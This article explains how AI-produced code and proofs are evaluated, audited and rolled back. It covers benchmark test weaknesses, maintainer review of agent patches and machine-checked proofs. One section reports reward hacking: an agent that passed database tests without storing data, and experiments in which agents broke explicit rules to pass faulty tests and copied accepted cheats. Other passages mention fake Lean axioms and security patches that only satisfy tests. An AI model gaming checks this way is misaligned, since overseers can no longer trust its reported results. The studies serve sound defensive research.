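# Automated evaluation, auditing and rollback for AI-produced work

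## What checking AI-produced work involves

Organisations use automated evaluation, auditing and rollback to check the work of AI systems, record how it was produced, and undo it when it turns out to be wrong. Long before AI, engineers at software companies tested one another's code, kept its history and restored an old version after a bad release. AI has changed how much work arrives and who does it. A coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs without a person typing each step) can do hours of work and return a finished change. Other agents run experiments, draft papers or write mathematical proofs. Any piece of work an agent produces, from a two-line correction to a whole paper, is called an artifact.

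### The life of one pull request

Suppose an online shop pays its suppliers from a monthly sales report, and an employee notices that the report leaves out the last day of the month. She files a request to include that day's orders. A coding agent searches the code, finds that the report stops counting at the start of the last day instead of the end, and moves the cutoff. It also writes a test that fails unless the report counts all three of a set of made-up orders, one of them dated the 31st. Then it opens a pull request, a proposed code change that waits for review before it joins the main codebase.

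The change then goes through several checks. A check is any procedure, carried out by a program, a model or a person, that accepts or rejects an artifact. A server runs the new test and a few thousand older ones, and they all pass. An AI reviewer, a second model used to find faults, flags that the report might crash in a month with no orders. The warning is mistaken, because another part of the program already handles empty months. A human engineer reads the two changed lines, dismisses the warning and approves the change. The change merges, and the new code runs that night.

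All along, the shop's systems have been saving the request, the agent's commands and their output, the test results, the reviewer's warning, and the name of the engineer who approved the change. These form the audit trail, the record of the steps, inputs, tool calls (the agent's uses of other programs) and approvals that led to it.

On the first of the next month, the shop overpays its suppliers. Years earlier, someone had noticed the missing day and written a separate script that adds the last day's orders to the payment file. The report now includes those orders too, so the shop counts them twice. An engineer reverts the pull request. This is a rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state or cancelling the effects of what happened since. The revert takes a minute but does not recover the money. For that, the shop needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets one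 nobody can erase. The shop writes to the suppliers and deducts the excess from their next payment.

### Whether it is correct, how it came about, whether it can be undone

The shop's audit trail is complete, showing which model wrote the lines, in answer to which request, and who approved them, but the change was still wrong. Conversely, an engineer may paste a good function from a chatbot window into the code, and a year later nobody can establish its provenance (the data, code, model and person it came from). Reversibility is separate from both correctness and provenance. The shop could take back its code but not its payments, and that would have been true even if the payments had been right.

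People often confuse evaluation, auditing and rollback. A company with thorough logs may believe it has checked its work, but the logs only make a later investigation possible. A team that can revert a change in a minute may decide to check less, which is sensible for the colour of a web page but reckless for anything that sends money.

How closely the questions are connected depends on the artifact. A proof-checking program can confirm each step of a formal proof, and how the author found the proof does not affect whether it holds. The history of an experimental result, however, is part of the evidence that it is correct, because a reader cannot judge an accuracy score of 83% without knowing which data, code and run produced it. Retracting a published paper does not undo the decisions that readers have already based on it.

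### Building to specification and building the right thing

A specification is a statement of what an artifact is supposed to do, and a check compares the artifact with that statement. The employee's request was a short specification. The agent met it exactly, but nobody had written down that the shop wanted the payments to be correct.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) distinguishes two errors. The builder can misunderstand the requirements, or the requirements can be wrong without anyone noticing, for instance because whoever wrote them left out necessary context. The shop made the second error, and the missing context was the old script. Human teams have always made both errors. According to the paper, people working with agents also have to learn tools that are new and keep changing, while the volume of output grows.

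Some tasks are almost completely specified. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes one in *When AI builds itself*. The company gives each new model the same exercise, which is to take code that trains a small AI model and make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic fixes the goal and the measure in advance, so a program can score the result. The average speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

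Other tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer is not sure what the answer will look like, so somebody has to judge the outcome. Anthropic uses another Claude model as the judge, which counts a session as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user asked and needed no correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but the judge has error rates of its own. OpenAI has the same difficulty when it tracks how often agents succeed at its researchers' tasks. The success rates in its *Research acceleration* (2026) leave out cases in which its classifier could not determine the outcome.

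Code that works may still be unacceptable. For Anthropic, good code also has to be code that another engineer can understand and build on. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) reports a similar distinction by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, between code that compiles and passes its tests and software that is correct, secure and maintainable. A machine can confirm in seconds that code compiles and passes its tests, but checking for the other qualities takes judgement, and a specification rarely spells them out.

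### Reading code and verifying it

The shop's engineer read the two changed lines and correctly understood what they did. The fault came from how they interacted with a script that was not on the screen, so the engineer could not have found it by studying those two lines alone.

Verifying code means getting evidence of what it does, by running it on real data, comparing its output with a figure from another source, or proving that it has a particular property. Someone who hadn't read any of the program could have spotted the doubled day immediately by using the new code to produce last month's payment file and comparing the total with the shop's sales ledger.

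Reading the code is still worthwhile. A reader can find problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a password in plain text or a special case that makes the test pass without fixing the fault. The reader also learns how the system works, which a successful run does not show. Approval is a separate step, and an engineer can approve code after reading it carefully, after a trial run, or after neither. How often engineers approve code without either check matters more as the volume of code grows.

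### Two kinds of error

A false acceptance occurs when a check passes an incorrect artifact, and a false rejection occurs when it fails a correct one. Suppose a company's agents open 100 pull requests, 20 of which are wrong, and the company runs one check on all of them.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact is right | 70 | 10 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Artifact is wrong | 5 (false acceptances) | 15 | 20 |
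| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The usual measures for reviewers, whether human or AI, are precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real. If each rejection counts as one reported problem, the check in the table has a precision of 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of real problems that the reviewer reports, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. Developers waste time on false reports when precision is low, and faults reach users when recall is low. A single score for overall accuracy doesn't separate these two kinds of error. The check in the table gives the right verdict 85 times in 100, but a check that accepted everything would be right 80 times with a recall of zero.

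Precision also depends on how good the incoming work is. Suppose the agents improve, so that only 4 pull requests in 100 are wrong, and the check still catches three quarters of the wrong ones and rejects one in eight of the right ones. It now rejects 3 wrong pull requests and 12 right ones. Precision has dropped from 60% to 20%, although the check is no worse and only one wrong change gets through instead of five. Engineers who have learned that four warnings in five are mistaken will be quick to dismiss the next one, as the shop's engineer was.

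The table makes measurement look easier than it is, because it assumes somebody knows which 20 were wrong. In practice, false rejections are found quickly because developers object to them, while false acceptances are found only when something breaks, if at all. One way to address this is to start from known failures. Anthropic checked how many of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai would have been caught by its automated reviewer, which now reads every proposed change before it merges. The reviewer would have caught roughly a third. This figure measures recall on a hard sample, since engineers had already missed every one of those bugs. It excludes bugs that never caused an incident, and it comes without a count of the false alarms the same reviews would have raised, so it can't be used to estimate precision.

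### How much code AI now writes

An error rate that is tolerable for 100 pull requests may not be tolerable for 800. At the same accuracy, the check in the table would let through 40 wrong changes instead of 5. The factor of eight comes from Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The comparison is loose because Anthropic counts lines of code, not pull requests, and the company warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

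Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview. The 80% figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative, because other programs generated some of the remaining lines and because gaps in the attribution system prevent Anthropic from identifying exactly which lines Claude wrote.

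AI generated 75% of all new code at Google as of April 2026, and engineers approved it (Google, 2026). The share was 50% the previous fall and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Fraga's *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (2026) reported in October that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, no longer considers the percentage relevant and that Google now tracks productivity and quality.

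OpenAI's figure is the vaguest of the three. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code, and added, "It's hard to know what percent is not". The Next Web points out that this could mean that AI writes 80% of the lines or that it plays some part in 80% of the coding work, and finds that his remark fits the second reading better. Accounts of how fast the change came also differ in what they measure. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026), the tools went from writing 20% of code to 80% during December. The Next Web reports that Brockman used the same two numbers in an earlier interview for the share of typical engineering tasks that the models could do. Brockman also said that OpenAI keeps a human responsible for all the code it merges.

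OpenAI's newer statement, from September 2026, gives no share of code, but reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

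The laboratories are not typical of the industry. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) cites a survey by the software company Sonar, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. The survey covers an earlier period and uses a looser definition than the laboratories' figures, so the two are hard to compare. The volume of code is clearly growing everywhere, though. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved code changes) in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, by Anthropic's count.

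These shares describe where code came from. None of them includes a false acceptance rate, and the phrase "approved by engineers" doesn't indicate how reliable that approval is.

Some of this code goes into making the next models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. The gain came mainly from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone.

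AI systems now help to build their successors, so a flaw that a check misses can end up in a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues warn that the flaw may then be undetectable, and that removing it means retraining the model. Anthropic also warns that the occasional misalignment of today's models could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control of the systems.

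## What a passing test shows

A test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for whatever determines the expected result. In the shop's test, the oracle was the number three, the count of made-up orders the report had to include. An oracle can also be an older version of the program, another department's ledger, or a person who judges the output.

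A passing test shows that the code's output matched one oracle on the inputs somebody chose. The shop's oracle was correct for the report but did not cover the payment file.

### How tests grade a code change

Much of the evidence on how far to trust tests comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. The best known for code is SWE-bench. Each of its tasks starts from a problem that somebody reported in an open-source project and a programmer later fixed. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A program then runs tests that the agent never sees. Some of them fail on the old code and must pass once the patch is applied. Others already passed and must keep passing, so that the patch doesn't fix one thing by breaking another. A patch solves the task only if it passes both groups of tests (Aggarwal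 and Hu, 2026, *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*).

A test that already passes on the unfixed code is no evidence that the fix works. Agents often write such tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster, and in 17 of 28 merged fixes the accompanying tests also passed on the old code. A speed-up doesn't change the code's output, so these tests could pass without showing whether the code had become faster. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes themselves, 18 made the main workload faster.

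SWE-bench grades a solution using the tests that the original programmer wrote to confirm one particular fix. OpenAI had annotators screen 1,699 of the tasks for problems and released the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. By September 2026, the top model solved 97% of them, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

### Whether a maintainer would merge it

In March 2026, four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 tasks for METR (2026). Maintainers are programmers who accept or refuse changes to a project, and these four came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The patches came from five models, from the oldest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, METR sent the maintainers only patches that had passed the automated grader and counted the rest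 as failures.

The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. They may sometimes have guessed, because AI code has recognisable patterns and the human patches were already in the projects' history.

Reviewers are also inconsistent, so a raw acceptance rate would make the agents' patches look worse than they are. To correct for this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided every acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%.

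After the adjustment, the maintainers' rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated grader's (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was about 35 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. METR also tried a looser bar, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and the scores still came out at about half.

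The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. Some patches worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere, and some did not fix the reported problem at all, although they had passed the tests for it. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, fewer patches failed the tests, and maintainers criticized more of them for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. Only the functional failures and the breakages count as false acceptances by the tests, because test suites are not designed to catch poor style.

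METR also used the verdicts to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes using the grader's verdicts and 8 minutes using the maintainers'. These estimates are rough because the tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate.

The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. METR does not claim that the models could not produce mergeable work, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the complaints. The maintainers could not run the projects' automatic checks, which made the review less realistic, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the 24 points are not an estimate for current models. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that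 passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, expects even a tenfold gap to close fast at the present rate of progress.

Newer models still show a gap, though on other measures. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a simulated software company where agents had to piece together requirements from 26 simulated colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed about 63% of the tests that had to go from failing to passing, but fully completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. Some of the gap is arithmetic, because the first figure counts single tests and the second counts whole assignments.

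Code can behave correctly and still give a maintainer reason to object. One task in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, was to add a function through which a program would print all its warnings. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and the others straight to the error output. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through the function, so a test of the program's current output would give the same result for both versions. But if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line of these warnings will move.

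### Too strict and too weak

Ganhotra (2026) recounts in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised developers to move to a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Over eight months, the pass rate of leading models on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, for *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July.

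An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents with access to each project's code investigated them several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation of it. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the true number may be higher.

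OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds. Overly strict tests require implementation details that the task never mentions. Underspecified prompts leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce. Both cause false rejections. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch passes. Misleading prompts lead the agent towards behaviour that the tests penalise. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%.

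These counts also cast doubt on the top score. If 27% of the tasks are broken, at most 73% are sound, so a model that passes 80% has passed some broken ones. Weak tests explain some of those passes. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes a strict test must have guessed the unstated detail, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it from training.

Aggarwal and Hu give an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A bug report described a date field that crashed when somebody submitted an enormous year. The hidden test required the repaired field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which the report never mentions. A patch fails if it stops the crash and returns the submitted values, even though the field already does this for other invalid dates. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI models to find tasks whose tests had unstated requirements, and flagged 23% of SWE-bench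 Verified. They then had a model loosen those requirements and re-ran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% passed. Looser tests let more patches through whether or not the originals were too strict, so the researchers also forced the model to loosen tests that neither of the first two models had flagged, and there 29% passed. They regard the resulting gains in score as an upper bound.

Another Django task shows the opposite fault. The agent had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password passed. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) generated extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the originals. About one in five failed, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Weak tests are especially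 risky for security fixes, because an attacker needs only one route that the tests missed. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six serious vulnerabilities and found that the models often added code that satisfied the tests but left the root cause in place.

The evidence on strict tests also applies to METR's result. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch the grader failed, and in a check of 27 tasks it found only one where the grader had rejected valid work. Aggarwal and Hu's figures suggest that such cases are more common. Both findings can hold, because METR's check was small and not random, and maintainers may refuse even a correct patch. If strict tests are as common as Aggarwal and Hu think, the real gap is probably somewhat below 24 points.

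People who build tests tend to suspect the model first. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects that researchers found in their own test suite, 24 of which caused false rejections. They had initially blamed the model in all but one case.

### When the agent can try again

Agents rarely stop at one try, and a common method is to generate solutions until one passes. If the test accepts a wrong solution, the search ends with that answer, whereas a false rejection leads to another attempt.

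Suppose a share p of the attempts at a task is correct, and correct attempts always pass. Wrong attempts make up the remaining 1 − p, and each passes with probability f. The accepted attempts then consist of p correct ones and (1 − p)f wrong ones, so the share of accepted work that is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If a task is hard, with p at 1%, and the test is good, with f at 2%, then 100 of 10,000 attempts are correct and pass. Of the 9,900 wrong attempts, 198 also pass. Only 100 of the 298 accepted attempts, about 34%, are therefore correct. The table gives this share for other values of p and f.

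| Correct attempts (p) | f = 40% | f = 2% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 22% | 85% | 99% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 34% | 91% |

The 40% column is plausible. If the stronger tests of Yu and colleagues are right, the leading agent got 37.8% of all tasks wrong, and on 16.6% of all tasks its wrong solution had passed the original tests. That makes f about 44% (16.6/37.8).

More attempts do not make a passing answer more likely to be correct. With p at 1% and f at 2%, there is a 95% chance that something has passed after 100 attempts, but the first attempt to pass is still correct only 34% of the time. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) conclude that a cheaper, weaker model cannot match a strong one, however many attempts it makes, if the strong model's single attempt is right more often than the weaker model's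 accepted attempts. They also ran a much larger set of tests on solutions that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and found that the weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted solutions that were wrong. Their models are old, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found the same correlation on three sets of programming problems.

When tasks differ in difficulty, a solution that passes its tests on a later attempt is less likely to be correct than one that passes on the first. Stroebl and colleagues describe a small model that gets easy tasks right 87% of the time and hard ones 13%, with 58% of the tasks easy and tests that catch three quarters of wrong answers. On those figures, a solution that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third, because each failure makes it more likely that the task is hard. A reviewer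 would therefore want to know how many attempts came before a pass.

The formula is generous in two respects. Strict tests reject some correct attempts, and if they reject half of them, the 34% drops to 20%. It also treats the attempts as independent. An agent that reads the error message and adjusts its code is aiming at the test, which can raise f with every round. (A proof checker accepts no invalid proof, so there f is zero as far as the proved statement goes.)

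### Passing the test without doing the work

*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells a case from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests even though it no longer stored data. The test values followed a pattern, so the program calculated the expected answers instead of retrieving them.

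Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading, and agents do it even when their instructions forbid it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that tested whether reward hacking spreads. The agents got programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. They were instructed not to alter the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent that passed the faulty test had therefore almost certainly cheated.

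When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Once the file held an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling the agents that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

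Rejecting the cheat was a weak defence. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file also cheated. When the file included a note that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid considers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, which fits the finding that they copied the same code more often with the label than without it. The file also gives a working method to agents whose honest attempts keep failing, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats too.

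Warnings from honest agents worked better when they came early. When the cheat was unlabelled, a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

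Most of these experiments used the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, though Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. No task could be passed honestly, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents cheat on ordinary work. They show that one accepted cheat can lead to more when agents read one another's results. A team can check for impossible tasks before assigning them. *SpecGuard* (2026) translates a task's description and its tests into the proof-checking language Lean, and in eight cases produced a machine-checked proof that no program could satisfy both.

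### Making tests harder to fool

Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agent cannot see and so cannot tailor its work to. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports on systems that scored above 90 on the examples they could see but averaged 9.9 on unseen tests, partly because some of the programs failed to run. Hidden tests become less useful as they are reused. If the agent may resubmit after each refusal, repeated attempts again raise the chance that faulty work passes, and tests that many laboratories share can end up in training data, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified. Hiding a test also makes it more important that the task mentions everything the test requires.

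A model can write extra tests more cheaply than an engineer can. Yu and colleagues had one model write plausible but wrong patches that passed all the existing tests, and then generated tests to reject them. They also loosened any test that rejected a correct alternative. Without such correction, generated tests accept some wrong code and reject some correct code. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) asked four coding agents to turn written specifications into checks for 291 tasks. The agents' checks missed a violation on 18% to 35% of the tasks and rejected valid code on 15% to 27%. Lu and colleagues apply a simpler filter to tests that agents submit with their own patches, requiring the tests to fail on the unfixed code.

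In property-based testing, the oracle is a rule that should hold for every input, rather than a list of expected answers. The tester writes the rule, and a program checks it on hundreds or thousands of random inputs. For Stoica's database, the rule would be that reading a key returns whatever the user last stored under it. Random values have no pattern to exploit, so the agent's version would have failed almost at once. Random inputs can still miss a rare fault, which is one reason to want a proof. The rule can also be too weak. A sorting function that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that no item is smaller than the one before it, so the tester also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input.

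## What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A proof can show that a function correctly sorts every possible list, while tests can show only that it sorted the lists somebody tried. For a proof, somebody first has to state the property in a formal language, where every term has an exact definition. A program called a proof checker then confirms that the property follows from the definitions. Lean and Rocq are two widely used proof checkers.

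### From statement to accepted proof

Lean represents a proof as an object that a program can inspect. Here is a complete example, in one line:

`theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`

Everything before := is the formal statement. It asserts that "B and A" holds for any two propositions A and B, given a proof h of "A and B". Everything after := is the proof term, the object that is supposed to prove the statement. Here it is a pair of the second part of h followed by the first.

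The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks whether the term proves the statement. Since h proves "A and B", its first part proves A and its second part proves B. A proof of B followed by a proof of A proves "B and A", which is the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem. If the author had forgotten to swap the parts, the kernel would have rejected the term for having a proof of A where the statement requires one of B, although few human readers would object to the order. A long proof contains millions of steps like these, and the kernel checks them all.

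The kernel checks a term the same way whether a professor wrote it or a model guessed it on the thousandth try. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, therefore considers writing proofs one of the best applications for language models. If a model produces nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. These repeated attempts do no harm as long as the kernel is sound, whereas with a weak test they can let wrong code through.

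Kleppmann was slightly too confident in thinking it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, notes that the kernel has had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let through a proof of something false. One precaution is to run the same proof through a second kernel written by other programmers, because a false proof would then have to exploit flaws in both. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) did this for a proof by OpenAI's models. Two kernels, one in C++ and one in Rust, accepted all 95,910 of the proof's definitions and theorems.

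An agent can also cheat even when the kernel works correctly. Lean lets an author declare an axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof, as the Ethereum Foundation explains in a review of one verified system. An agent that cannot prove a theorem could declare it as an axiom or replace it with an easier theorem of the same name. A tool called comparator guards against this by comparing the finished theorem with the one that people approved. The company Axiom runs it on everything its proving agents produce.

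### Specifying a sorting function

A proof checker doesn't remove the problem of the sorting function that always returns an empty list. The kernel would accept a proof that its output is always in order, because that is true. A specification that rules the function out has two parts:

1. No item in the output is smaller than the item before it.
2. Every value occurs exactly as many times in the output as in the input.

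The second part needs to count how many times each value appears. If the specification only required the same values to appear in both lists, a function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which in a list of payments would leave one supplier unpaid.

A short proof can cover lists of every length. Insertion sort, a simple sorting method, takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. It begins with an empty list, which is in order. Each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly that item, so the result is correct after any number of insertions.

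Even the two-part specification doesn't limit how long the function may take, so a program that needs a century to sort a thousand names would satisfy it.

### No crashes in 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs about real software were rare because they took experts years. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years and was 200,000 lines long, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

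Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to detect crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected outcome of each fuzz test into a formal statement about all inputs. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

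EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. For each one, the proof guarantees that the compiled test program will exit normally on any input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could cover them all. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a RISC-V processor with a simplified model of Linux. They therefore don't cover faults that appear only when several threads use a library at once.

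The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives its length as 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives it as a billion. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. It patched some of them, and in those cases the proof applies to the patched code. Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so the figure of 123 libraries is not a success rate.

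The new proofs took a few weeks and seL4's took 20 person-years, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The new proofs show only that the programs don't crash. An image library that decoded every photograph upside down could still be proved crash-free. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers faults like this, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

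AI has also proved stronger properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that Google DeepMind's agents verified the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents proved properties including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The proofs apply to the library's unmodified code, at the level of machine instructions.

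### Research mathematics

The same method works for research claims. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Claude worked for 11 days, largely on its own, and wrote 13 million lines of Lean containing 29,500 intermediate theorems. Readers who trust the kernel can skip the intermediate theorems and check only the final statement, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2.

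OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, and about 45% of them came with Lean code. Three papers have since been retracted because they contained a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel would reject a step with the wrong sign. But Xena warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and as of mid-November nobody had done so systematically for OpenAI's collection.

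Readers also need to know which of a paper's claims the Lean code covers. In December, OpenAI posted six papers arguing that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. The conjecture states that any space with the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere also has the same smooth structure, which is roughly what mathematicians need to do calculus on it. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, and Lean accepted the proof of one, according to a public build report. The papers also claim that infinitely many such spaces exist, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the accepted theorem is narrower.

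In a November paper, OpenAI put the exponent of matrix multiplication at 9/4, but the paper's formal version covered only part of the work (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The 111-page paper includes a result on how hard it is to detect repeated items in a list. OpenAI formalized that result for one kind of computing network but not for general Boolean circuits, the usual model of computer hardware. Go Check Yourself wrote the missing step in Lean and checked it.

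Fermat's theorem can be stated with school arithmetic, but other statements depend on definitions that are easy to get wrong. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about which problems computers cannot solve quickly. OpenAI announced in October that its AI had disproved the conjecture, and released Lean code with the paper. A formal version has to define "algorithm" and "running time", and if either definition is wrong, Lean could accept a proof of a different statement.

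### Models prove better than they specify

AI systems are now very good at proving statements that somebody else has written. In 2025, when Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that it could complete many complex proof steps but needed an expert to manage the project. Logical Intelligence has since reported scoring 99.4% on PutnamBench, a set of university mathematics competition problems that people had already translated into formal language. Theorem's *lf-lean* reports that AI translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook from Rocq to Lean and verified the result. This took about two working days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years to do it by hand.

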